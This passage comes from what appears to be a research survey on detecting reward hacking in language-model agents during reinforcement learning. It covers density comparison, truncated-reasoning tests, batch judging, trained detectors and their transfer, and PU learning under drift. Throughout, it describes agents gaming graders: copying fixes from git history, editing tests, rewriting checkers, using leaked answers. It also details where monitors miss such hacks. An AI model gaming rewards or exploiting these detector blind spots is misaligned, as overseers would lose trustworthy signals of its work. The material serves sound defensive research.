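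| Outlier detection against the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a hack 6 to 23 times sooner than random review. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, however, a version that simply favoured the densest parts of the group's own map did about as well, so the evidence that the comparison itself matters comes mainly from ImpossibleBench.

Outlier detection did worse than the full method on all three, even though the researchers chose its settings using the correct answers. It ranks actions by how badly they fit the other groups, so an unusual action that occurs once can rank as high as one that recurs. A policy that has learned a hack tends to repeat it. Hodoscope instead looks for regions where one group's actions are dense and the other groups' are sparse.

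These savings depend on knowledge a developer would lack in practice. The researchers counted only within the group that contained the hack. A developer who doesn't know which group that is would have to start a list for each one, and Commit0 had 15 models. The savings also depend on the reviewer recognising the hack on sight. On SWE-bench, any `git log` or `git show` command counted as a hack, but Gui regards a plain `git log --all` as honest work, and a reviewer who agreed would read past the first few of these commands. The tool is also better at finding one example than many. On ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions on the list contained 1.2 confirmed hacks on average.

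### Groups that hack alike

A short calculation shows what the comparison relies on. Suppose that honest actions have the same distribution in every group, that hacking actions do too, and that only the mix varies. If hacks make up a share α of one group's actions and an average share β of the others', the density difference becomes:

Δ(*p*) = (α − β) × [*f*_hack(*p*) − *f*_honest(*p*)]

The comparison group can contain hacks, as long as they are less common there than in the other group. But when both groups have the same rate of hacks (α = β), the difference between them is zero everywhere, however common the hack is.

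Comparing current models with one another could easily miss a hack that most of them share. In Gui's experiment, nearly every model searched for a leaked answer, so a comparison between those models would have shown little. A developer could instead compare a policy with an earlier checkpoint of itself, or compare its behaviour in two environments that are unlikely to share a flaw. However, honest work also varies between checkpoints and environments, so these comparisons flag many harmless differences.

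Rare hacks are hard to detect even when they are distinctive. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task using an online solution, one case for o3, and none for any other model. Hacking was concentrated in two models, as this view predicts, but three cases are unlikely to form a visible cluster.

Subtracting densities also makes rare hacks harder to see than dividing them, as PU learning does. If one behaviour rises from 30% of actions to 35% and another from 0.1% to 0.5%, the rarer one has the larger ratio (5 against 1.17) but the smaller difference (0.4 percentage points against 5), so subtraction ranks it below the common one. Subtraction is less sensitive to noise, though, because a ratio of two tiny densities can be large by chance.

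Distinctive behaviour can also emerge from a single training run. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to describe what agents were doing in a multi-agent environment. One feature captured duplicate messages, which the agent had a reason to send because each message earned a reward of 0.02. The researchers found that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. If hacks often spread to unrewarded behaviour in this way, a reviewer might notice the harmless duplication before the hack itself.

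### Reward that arrives too early

Hacks are expected to take little effort because of how training works. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that optimisation shifts towards surface features that earn a high score from a grader because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Agents often justify their hacks the same way. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits. A typical one was that checking a folder for ready-made summaries would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs".

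The length of the written reasoning doesn't measure effort well, because a model that already has the answer can still write a long justification for it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, instead measure how much of the reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. Their truncated-reasoning test takes a finished piece of reasoning, keeps only the first part and makes the model answer at once. The grader scores the forced answers, and the test repeats this at several cutting points. If *r*(*t*) is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction *t* of its reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

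score = ∫₀¹ *r*(*t*) d*t*

Suppose the test cuts two rollouts at five points and gets these average rewards:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Hack | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

The honest and hacking rollouts both end with full reward, and their reasoning could be equally long and plausible. The honest model needs most of its reasoning to earn that reward, while the hacking model needs almost none. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of the policy before training, which they assume doesn't hack.

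They tested the method on models trained with planted loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as the problem's number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. One coding loophole was a solution in the prompt, which the model was told not to use. The other was a grader that rewarded any program containing the word "else".

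The resulting hacks could be hard to see in the text. One problem asked how many carrots a chess knight could earn by moving around a board, and the hint was 0. The model worked out a net gain of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0. To label such cases, the researchers checked whether the model still succeeded when they gave it a wrong hint or regraded its answer without the loophole.

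When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with a hint in every maths problem, the test reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, reached about 0.7 by reading the reasoning. On code with a solution in the prompt, the test reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The test still reached an F1 above 0.8 when only part of the maths training data had a loophole. Wang and colleagues report gains of more than 65% over their strongest text monitor in maths and more than 30% in coding.

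They also used the scores to look for the loophole itself. An algorithm split the rollouts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, and a language model compared the two and correctly identified the disguised answers. But the prompt told the language model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment therefore shows that the scores separated the two kinds of problem, but it doesn't test whether the method can find a loophole that nobody suspects.

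The test needs a grader that can score many partial attempts. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a grader by forcing the model to answer early and comparing each forced answer with its own final answer. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on 50 school maths problems, with and without the answer as a hint, and recorded the earliest point in the reasoning at which at least four of five forced answers matched the final one. The median was 73% of the way through without the hint and 3% with it. The AUROC was 0.878, and 0.931 for the 40 problems that the model solved both ways. This is an easy case, because the hint stayed in the prompt when the model was forced to answer. The model had also not learned to exploit anything through training.

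### Hacks that take as much work as the task

Neither test can detect a hack that takes as much effort as honest work. Training makes such hacks less likely but doesn't rule them out. When Wang and colleagues replaced the hint "12" with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, and then with longer calculations, the model took more training steps to learn the hack but still reached nearly full reward in every case.

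They argue that laborious hacks are easier to detect in the model's written reasoning, because a model that must calculate its way to the leaked answer tends to write the calculation down. The 72-billion-parameter monitor could recognise these hacks. A text monitor and the truncated-reasoning test could therefore each catch hacks that the other misses, provided the model reasons in writing. Recent models do more of their work without visible reasoning, and AISI counts text-based reasoning among the properties that may not last.

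An agent can put effort into more things than a model answering a maths problem can. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent working on an early version of a task ran its own code on the grading machine. Such an attack could take as many steps as the repair the agent was supposed to make.

For a copied bug fix, the result would depend on when the agent finds the fix. If it finds the commit after 10% of the rollout and fills the rest with plausible analysis, cuts after that point earn full reward and the score is about 0.9. If it first searches the disk for 80% of the rollout, the score is about 0.2, which an honest solution might also get. The test detects that an answer was available early, but not where it came from. Wang and colleagues tested single answers without tools, so a developer applying the method to agents would also have to restore the files to their state at each cut.

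The test can also flag honest work. A model may be able to answer an easy problem without writing any reasoning, and some models keep reasoning long after they have reached the right answer. Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be guessed early. If the initial policy already hacks, the threshold is higher and later hacks look normal. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on problems believed to have no loophole, but this again requires a small set of clean examples.

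### Contrast within a batch

A third approach is to show a language model several rollouts at once and ask which ones are hacks. Training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, already produces suitable groups, because the policy makes several attempts at each task and GRPO rewards each attempt relative to the others. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the policy judge pairs of coding attempts during training. The attempts in each pair are at the same task and have the same test result, but the purpose is to reward useful progress, not to find hacks.

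Deshpande and colleagues built the TRACE benchmark to test whether comparison helps. It contains 517 synthetic rollouts, of which 268 are hacks in 54 categories and 249 are honest. Claude Opus 4.5 generated them, with instructions to make each hack subtle and let it emerge gradually. It wrote the honest rollouts to resemble a particular hack without containing it. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%.

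The researchers gave six language models either one rollout at a time or groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% on single rollouts and 63% on groups. These scores, labelled "Detection Rate" in the benchmark, are macro F1, the average of the F1 for recognising hacks and the F1 for recognising honest work. They are not the share of hacks caught. With this mix of rollouts, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a detector with no false alarms would score 63% if it caught only 35% of the hacks.

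Claude Opus 4.5 scored below a coin toss on single rollouts because it missed most of the hacks, although it never flagged an honest rollout. When it judged rollouts in groups of ten, its score rose by 34 percentage points, more than any other model's. Comparing rollouts seems mainly to have made it less reluctant to call anything a hack, rather than better at telling hacks from honest work that looks similar.

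Most of the gain in naming the kind of hack came from going from one rollout to five, and going to ten added less. The models also did better as the share of honest rollouts in a group rose from 25% to 90%. When most rollouts in a group are hacks, the hack looks like the normal way to do the task. A policy that has fully learned a hack would produce such groups. In *hacktrace*, most passing solutions were cheats when training had no penalty, so comparing successful attempts at one problem would often have meant comparing cheats with each other.

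Judging several attempts together can introduce bias. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used a language model to locate the first error in each of several solutions, and found that the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution got the same label. A judge with a similar bias would tend to call the whole group honest or the whole group hacked. The TRACE benchmark also only approximates a training batch, because its rollouts come from 37 areas of engineering, while the attempts in a real batch share one task. Sharing a task could make a hack easier to spot, because the judge could compare it with an honest solution to the same problem.

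Even with comparison, the models were still better at categorizing hacks that are visible in the code than hacks that depend on context. Averaged over the group sizes, their scores for naming the right category ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for visible hacks such as modified tests, and from 0 to about 0.4 for context-dependent hacks such as leaked information and abuse of tools. Copying a fix from the git history is a context-dependent hack.

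The models' mistakes suggest a reason. They often accepted a rollout because the user in it had approved the result or because the agent had been open about its shortcut, and they dismissed some hacks as merely poor engineering. In each case the model had seen the relevant behaviour and judged it acceptable, so comparing more rollouts would not necessarily change that judgement.

Sometimes the rollout doesn't contain the evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a judge that saw only the task, the rollout and the outcome was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though the sample was small (40 rollouts). To label the rollouts themselves, the researchers also used the grader's source code and records of how the agent had earned its reward.

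### Where the assumptions went

The impossibility results for clean-only detection apply to all of these methods. Fang and colleagues' argument covers any fixed sign of cheating, because a hack could lack the sign and some honest work shows it. A developer who relies on the sign has to assume that such cases are rare in practice.

A developer with a clean set has to make assumptions about features that few people could judge, such as how far hacks lie from honest work among thousands of activations. General signs instead depend on assumptions about training and the environment, which a developer can sometimes make true. For example, the developer can keep an early checkpoint for comparison, or add honest rollouts from another model to a batch so that hacks remain a minority. But a developer who doesn't know what the flaw is can't deliberately build a comparison environment without it, so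 whether two environments differ in the right way is partly luck.

Testing a general sign of cheating against known hacks could make the sign look more reliable than it is. Known hacks are the ones somebody noticed, and people tend to notice behaviour that is unusual or suspiciously quick. Suppose half of all hacks are distinctive, and reviewers find 80% of those and 10% of the others. Distinctive hacks would then make up 89% of known hacks, even though they are only half of all hacks.

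A language-model judge that needs no training examples from the developer may still depend on examples from its own training, since its training data probably included many descriptions of edited tests and hard-coded answers. That would help explain why models detect those hacks more easily than context-dependent ones, and why Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the `git log` exploit only after being given a description of it. Hodoscope leaves the judgement to people, who can investigate further but also have to know what honest work looks like.

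One way to reduce this dependence is to decide in advance what evidence counts. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts behavior as an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show that purpose. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because some models output much more of it than others. Language models read every rollout, and people checked each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. Requiring evidence from the commands is practical for a released benchmark, where missing an ambiguous case may be better than wrongly reporting an exploit attempt. However, this rule would miss an agent that opens a commit for a legitimate reason and then copies what it finds without saying so.

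General signs can also supply the examples that other detectors lack. Zhong and colleagues took six actions that Hodoscope had surfaced on ImpossibleBench, explained why each was a hack, and added them to the prompt of a language-model judge. The judge's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort, it fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and recall at a 5% false-positive rate dropped from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks and weakened its broader judgement.

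## Do detectors recognise kinds of hack absent from their training data?

The four views differ first on transfer. A detector trained on made-up hacks can catch a novel hack only if what it learned applies to tricks it has never seen, and a judge that looks for general signs of hacking needs those signs to hold for new tricks. Researchers have tested transfer on trained detectors and on judges with no special training. The results depend heavily on what they left out of the training data.

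### Four things to leave out

The usual test shuffles all the examples and holds some out for evaluation. Every test example then resembles training examples that were written by the same model from the same kind of prompt and labelled by the same rule. Suppose a detector trained on six sources learns one giveaway for each, such as a stock phrase in one source's hacks and an unusual length in another's. It would score an AUROC of 1 on a random split, but 0.5 on a seventh source with none of these giveaways.

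Quan and colleagues tested the same training method on sources included in the training data and on sources left out of it, using the small language model Qwen3.5-4B. When the training data included all six sources, training raised the AUROC on new prompts from 0.783 to 0.997, a gain of 0.214. When they left out one source at a time and tested on that source, training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, a gain of only 0.036. The comparison is rough because the first pair of figures pools the sources and the second averages over them.

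Tests of transfer can leave out four different things, listed here from the mildest test to the most severe.

| Left out of training | New to the detector | Possibly still familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The task | The kind of hack, the model and the style of the data |
| A kind of hack | The trick | The environment, the model and the style of the data |
| A whole source | The tasks, the style and often the model | The kinds of hack |
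| A format | The layout of each example, and usually its source | Some of the behaviours |

The order is only approximate. If a new source contains only familiar hacks, it tests whether a detector can handle a new style, which may be easier than recognising a new kind of hack in a familiar environment.

### What judges can do without training

A trained detector is worth building only if it outperforms a language model that just reads the rollout on new hacks. Quan and colleagues tested language models as untrained judges on 5,021 examples from six of RH-Detect's eleven sources. Each judge read the plain text, without seeing the source or category, and gave a probability that it showed reward hacking. The table shows the five judges that scored all six sources. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

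| Judge | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy on MALT and the TRACE benchmark | Accuracy on the other four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four stronger judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and the TRACE benchmark, which contain long rollouts with many tool calls. However, GPT-5 Nano, which wrongly flagged many clean responses, was 9.4 points more accurate on them.

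Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The four stronger judges were right on at least 98% of the examples about rewriting the code that computes the reward. They were right on 54% to 72% of the examples about tampering with the surrounding environment, such as a timeout setting, although there were at most 43 of these.

A judge's performance can also depend on what it is shown. Removing the agent's reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a subset of 800 examples. On a larger set, the same change raised the AUROC of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. This may be because plausible explanations mislead weak judges more easily.

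Most of the hacks in RH-Detect come from models prompted to hack. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested judges on hacks that emerged in training, using a prompt that described reward hacking in general but not the specific loophole. Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.82 on replaced test functions, 0.69 on agreement with a patient's wrong diagnosis and 0.66 on invented biographical facts. Probes trained on related bad behaviour scored within 0.05 of this judge on all three, so their training gave almost no advantage. On replaced test functions, another untrained judge, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.91, higher than the probe.

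Some hacks remain hard to recognise even with the full trajectory available. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) let models hack machine-learning research tasks and confirmed 505 successful hacks. A review of the trajectories missed 33 of them (6.5%), mostly on tasks where the finished work looked like legitimate modelling. It missed none on tasks such as hyperparameter search, where the exploit had to leave a visible trace.

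### New tasks with familiar exploits

Detectors usually do well when the problem is new but the kind of hack is not, as they did in *hacktrace*. But even this mild test can mislead if the hacks carry traces of how someone produced them, as in one dataset of agents working in a computer terminal.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass each task's checks without solving the task as intended. They confirmed 331 hackable environments and collected 3,632 hacks. GPT-5.4 then scored three versions of each hack against 2,352 honest rollouts from agents that had not been told to do this.

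| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Instruction removed and reasoning rewritten to hide the hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Instruction and all of the agent's commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The decline may not show that judges depend on written reasoning, because the original version also contains the instruction to hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) found that a classifier using only word counts from the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97, matching GPT-5.4, even though its only information about hacking was the words of the instruction. Rewriting didn't fully solve the problem, because the agent still mentioned being assigned an adversarial role in 34% of the rewritten hacks.

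Belenky and colleagues dropped those rollouts and trained a text encoder of about 14 million parameters on the rest, with a linear probe on its output. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. On the 442 test rollouts that both detectors scored, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.965 and caught 91% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 0.951 and 71% for GPT-5.4. But the encoder's training data came from the same three agent models and covered the same categories of exploit as the test data, so only the tasks were new.

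The encoder's advantage depended on the agent's reasoning. On the full test set, its AUROC was 0.947 with the reasoning and 0.621 without it. An encoder trained from the start without reasoning reached 0.763, so the actions alone carry some information. The hacks it caught often included commands that searched for the checking script or read its files. The ones it missed mostly used `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, which engineers use all the time. Looking for the checking script is a plausible sign of many exploits, but an agent that copies a fix from the git history doesn't need to look for it.

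These scores also call for caution because a test that compares hacks only with ordinary honest work can't show whether a judge recognises hacking or only the intention to hack. The full test set included rollouts where the agent was told to hack but did not succeed by hacking. GPT-5.4 gave these a median suspicion of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest work. About half of these agents earned no reward, and some of them may have tried to hack and failed, which would justify the suspicion.

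### New kinds of hack

A detector with narrow inputs can fail completely when the hack changes, even if the environment stays the same. In *hacktrace*, features describing test edits were useless where agents couldn't edit the tests. A language model that reads the whole response could in principle learn more general signs of hacking.

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to detect misbehaviour, using up to 153,581 examples of kinds that are easy to produce, such as insecure code and answers swayed by a hint. They then tested it on a kind absent from the training data, specification gaming, their term for exploiting loopholes in a task or its evaluation. The model missed 49% of these cases before training and 70% after training on the full dataset.

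Narrower training gave more extreme results. A model trained only on safety violations in code caught all of them in the test set but missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. A model trained on sycophantic answers to questions missed few cases of almost every type, but only because it also flagged 64% to 93% of the honest responses.

These figures come from yes-or-no decisions, so they depend on the detector's threshold as well as on how well it ranks hacks above non-hacks. Training on the full dataset also reduced false alarms, and a detector that flags less often will miss more hacks even if its ranking is as good as before. Without an AUROC, we can't tell how much of the rise in the miss rate from 49% to 70% a lower threshold would undo.

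In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested detectors across three behaviours: sycophancy, needlessly long answers, and code that games its tests. Their detector reads the activations of a reward model, a separate model that scores responses during training. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on long answers, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Detectors trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other behaviours, or the reverse, reached only 0.55 to 0.62. A detector trained and tested on code gaming reached 0.84.

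Hacking carried over to new behaviours more easily than the ability to detect it. A model trained only to cheat on coding tasks gave sycophantic answers 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although nothing rewarded it for sycophancy. EleutherAI also found that hacking spreads to new exploits, but because detection carries over less easily, this spread is weak evidence that a detector will transfer.

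### New sources

For the source test, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an example is a hack, and scored each example by the relative probability of "yes". Each row shows a detector trained without examples from the named source. The "after" column averages three training runs.

| Source left out | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
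|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien's realistic hacks | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE benchmark | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski prompts | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but without Jozdien's data the average change would be about −0.005.

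The largest gain and the only loss involved the two largest sources, each of which supplied more than half of the training examples when the other was left out. Training mostly on School of Reward Hacks greatly improved detection of Jozdien's hacks, but training mostly on Jozdien's data worsened detection of the hacks in School of Reward Hacks. One possible reason is that School of Reward Hacks usually pairs its hacks with honest answers and Jozdien's data don't, so a detector trained mostly on Jozdien's data could have learned to recognise topics instead of hacks. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

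The loss on School of Reward Hacks also depends on the training method. In a second experiment, the model reasoned before giving a probability, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for accurate probabilities. Its AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879, although that source was again absent from training. The gain wasn't statistically significant. Answers without a readable probability counted as 0.5, and the share with one rose from 61% to 68%, so part of the gain could come from formatting.

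A source left out of training doesn't necessarily contain new kinds of hack, because five of the six sources include "evaluation gaming", the category for hard-coded answers and modified tests. Under the benchmark's labels, only two categories appear in a single source, reward tampering in Countdown-Code and deception in MALT. Leaving out either source removes a whole category from the training data, and the detector still reached 0.999 on Countdown-Code and 0.937 on MALT.

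The Countdown-Code result is weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of hack than it seems. The agent in that environment is supposed to solve an arithmetic puzzle, and the hack is to rewrite the function that checks the answer. This hack is labelled reward tampering in the benchmark, but it closely resembles the modified tests in the TRACE benchmark, which remained in the training data. The untrained model had also already scored 0.969, which left little room for improvement through training.

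### Thresholds after training

A developer who wants to act on a detector's scores needs more than a good ranking. The scores should also be meaningful as probabilities, and training made them less so. The standard measure is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *q*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability the detector gave to the correct label of example *i*. Lower log loss is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.693. Across the six sources that Quan and colleagues left out in turn, average log loss rose from 0.550 to 1.373, even though average AUROC improved.

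The increase comes from confident mistakes. A hack with a score of 0.3 adds 1.2 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would catch the first hack but not the second. On the TRACE benchmark the NLL reached 3.707, the same as giving every correct label a probability of 2.5%, so a score near zero from such a detector is poor evidence that a rollout is honest.

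A detector can also rank hacks above honest rollouts but have a badly placed threshold. If two honest rollouts score 0.6 and 0.7 and two hacks score 0.8 and 0.9, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four. The problem was milder on the Matonski prompts, a set of computational tasks that expose the expected answers. Training raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.977 to 0.982, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 93% to 83%.

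As with the probes, the developer can reset the threshold using honest rollouts from the new environment, but recall on the new hack remains unknown.

### New formats

Quan and colleagues also trained detectors on multiple-choice questions, where the detector judges a selected answer instead of a full response. These detectors had an AUROC of 0.999 on new questions of the same type, but 0.492 on ordinary responses, which is about the same as guessing and down from 0.783 before training. Detectors trained on ordinary responses scored 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing and down from 0.587 before training.

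The change of format alone may not explain the failure, because the multiple-choice questions also come from different datasets and cover different behaviours, including sycophancy. The multiple-choice training was also about 26 times as long as the other training, and that much training on one narrow task may have erased general skills. Still, a coding agent's rollout differs from a short question and answer in many of the same ways, so a detector's success on short examples is weak evidence that it will work on agents.

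### A common signature or overlapping cues

This mixture of successes and failures has two possible explanations. Detectors may imperfectly learn a signature that hacks have in common, so that accuracy declines as hacks become less alike. Or they may learn cues specific to each source, which help on another source only when it contains similar ones. If the first explanation is right, training on more hacks should rarely make a detector much worse than it was before training, whereas large gains and large losses would both be unsurprising under the second.

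The best evidence that different kinds of hack share a signature comes from activations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B's activations when it reasoned towards a hack and when it declined one. They used the difference as a direction, then limited how far the model's activations could move along it. With a direction taken from coding rollouts, this also reduced hacking on natural-language tasks. Since changing the activations changed the behaviour, the direction can't merely reflect how somebody wrote or labelled the coding data.

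This is evidence about steering a model, not detecting hacks. Limiting a direction could make a model more honest in general, even if that direction doesn't cleanly separate hacks from honest work on a new task. Meek and colleagues also found that the directions for hacking and declining partly overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). They suggest that the shared part reflects the model reaching a decision and preparing to act. If so, a probe trained only to distinguish hacks from ordinary reasoning could learn to detect decisions in general, including honest ones.

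Beigi and colleagues chose some of their training examples by whether the activations moved in the direction that separates preferred from rejected answers, so their detector could have learned to detect that direction rather than hacking. To check, they built a test set that reversed the usual relationship between the direction and hacking. The detector's average AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while a probe that used the direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43. This rules out that shortcut and is evidence of a real signal within each kind of hack, but the weak transfer to and from code gaming suggests that different kinds don't share much of it.

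The text-based results favour the explanation that detectors rely on overlapping cues. A detector using word counts matched GPT-5.4 on Terminal Wrench by picking up the instruction to hack, and training on other sources made a detector much worse on School of Reward Hacks. The rise in missed specification gaming is weaker evidence for this explanation, because the threshold may also have moved. An imperfect signature could explain why training helps little, but it doesn't easily explain why training on more hacks makes a detector worse at recognising them.

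Both explanations can be partly right. Related hacks such as sycophancy and needless length may share a real signature, while most of a text detector's success on a distant source may come from cues. A detector trained on edited tests and hard-coded answers then offers little assurance to a developer worried about a copied bug fix.

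## What happens when honest work and hacks both change during training?

The views also differ on how well a detector works as the policy changes. By the end of a training run, honest work may no longer resemble the clean set the developer verified at the start, and hacks may no longer resemble those already labelled.

Changes in honest work during training cause problems for all four detection methods. A detector trained only on honest work flags a new honest strategy as an anomaly, and a comparison between the clean set and the pool flags it as a hack. The truncated-reasoning test sets its threshold using the policy before training, so it may flag a better policy that honestly needs less reasoning to reach an answer. A detector trained on made-up hacks depends less on the clean set, but the developer still needs current honest rollouts to set its threshold.

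### The same pool with different honest work

In the earlier example with three behaviours, at least 5% of the pool had to be hacks. That calculation assumed honest work had not changed since the developer verified the clean set. Suppose the policy has since learned that old commits often explain why code looks the way it does, so it now reads the commit history in 4.5% of honest rollouts instead of 1%.

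| Behaviour | Old honest work | Current honest work | Pool | Pool ÷ old | Pool ÷ current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.874 | 0.95 | 0.993 |
| Test edits | 0.07 | 0.075 | 0.0765 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| History reading | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.0495 | 4.95 | 1.10 |

Honest work can now make up as much as 0.874/0.88 = 99.3% of the pool, so the minimum share of hacks is 0.7% instead of 5%. In a pool of 100,000 rollouts, the minimum is about 680 hacks when estimated from current honest work, compared with 5,000 when estimated from the old clean set.

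Hacks could still make up 5% of the pool, but 76% of them would then have to be ordinary edits. If the developer flags only history reading and assumes that 5% of the pool are hacks, the old clean set gives an estimated recall of 80% and an estimated false-positive rate of 1%. The correct recall is 13.5%, and the correct false-positive rate is 4.5%.

Drift can also hide hacks. If the policy's rate of honest history reading had instead fallen from 4.5% to 1%, the old clean set would have given a minimum of 0.7% when the correct minimum was 5%.

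### When only one class changes

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, study a learner that has labelled positives from an earlier time, an unlabelled pool from that time and another unlabelled pool from now. The learner also knows the share of positives in each pool. With hacks as the positive class, there are three cases.

If only honest work changes, the labelled hacks still represent current hacks, so the developer can use ordinary PU learning on those hacks and the new pool and doesn't need the old pool.

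If only hacks change, the labelled hacks may be useless as examples of current ones. Learning is still possible, even if the old and new hacks have nothing in common, because the old pool contains honest work that still represents the present. The method has two steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled hacks and the old pool to estimate *h*(*x*), the probability that a rollout in the old pool is honest. Weight each rollout in that pool by this probability, which turns the pool into a substitute clean set.
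2. Train the final detector on the substitute clean set and the new pool, as a developer with a real clean set would.

For any loss ℓ, the average loss on honest work is then approximately:

R_n ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ℓ(*x*ᵢ) / (1 − π_old)

Here *n* is the size of the old pool and π_old is its share of hacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that this estimate is unbiased if the probabilities *h*(*x*) are correct.

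Suppose the old pool has 10,000 rollouts, of which 400 are hacks that edit tests. The other 9,600 are honest, with the old shares of 92% ordinary edits, 7% test edits and 1% history reading. The pool therefore contains 8,832 ordinary edits, 1,072 test edits and 96 cases of history reading. Of the test edits, 672 are honest, so each test edit gets a weight of 672/1,072, or about 0.63, and every other rollout gets a weight of 1. The weighted totals are 8,832, 672 and 96, which match the honest shares. Comparing them with the new pool shows the excess of history reading, even though every labelled hack was a test edit.

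The first step requires the labelled hacks to represent all the hacks in the old pool. Suppose another 100 of the 10,000 rollouts were copied fixes that nobody had noticed. The substitute clean set would count them as honest, which would raise its share of history reading from 1% to 2% and lower the minimum share of hacks in the new pool from 5% to 4%. The method can detect a hack that is new to the policy, but it is weaker against one that was already in the old pool and that the developer had missed.

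If both classes can change without limit, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions. In the example, the policy may have started copying fixes while its honest work stayed the same, or the new pool may consist entirely of honest work that has changed. The old labels and both pools would be identical in either case.

A developer with an old clean set instead of old labelled hacks can swap the classes, which reverses the first two cases.

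| What changes | With old labelled hacks | With an old clean set |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest work | Ordinary PU learning on the new pool | The two-step method |
| Only hacks | The two-step method | Ordinary PU learning on the new pool |
| Both, without limit | Impossible | Impossible |

PU learning with a clean set therefore handles new hacks easily, which is its main attraction. It can also handle new honest work, but only if the old pool already contained the current hacks in the same relative proportions and the developer knows the share of hacks in both pools. However, a clean set and a pool determine only the minimum share of hacks in that pool.

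Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments agree with the theory. In one test on handwritten digits, the labelled positives were 1s and 3s, the new positives were 5s and 7s, and the negatives were always 0s and 2s. Their methods misclassified 3.1% to 4.0% of the new digits, compared with 30.9% for ordinary PU learning and 1.1% for a classifier trained on labels from the new data. On a similar task where nothing had changed, ordinary PU learning did better, with an error of 5.5% compared with 10.0% to 11.6% for their methods.

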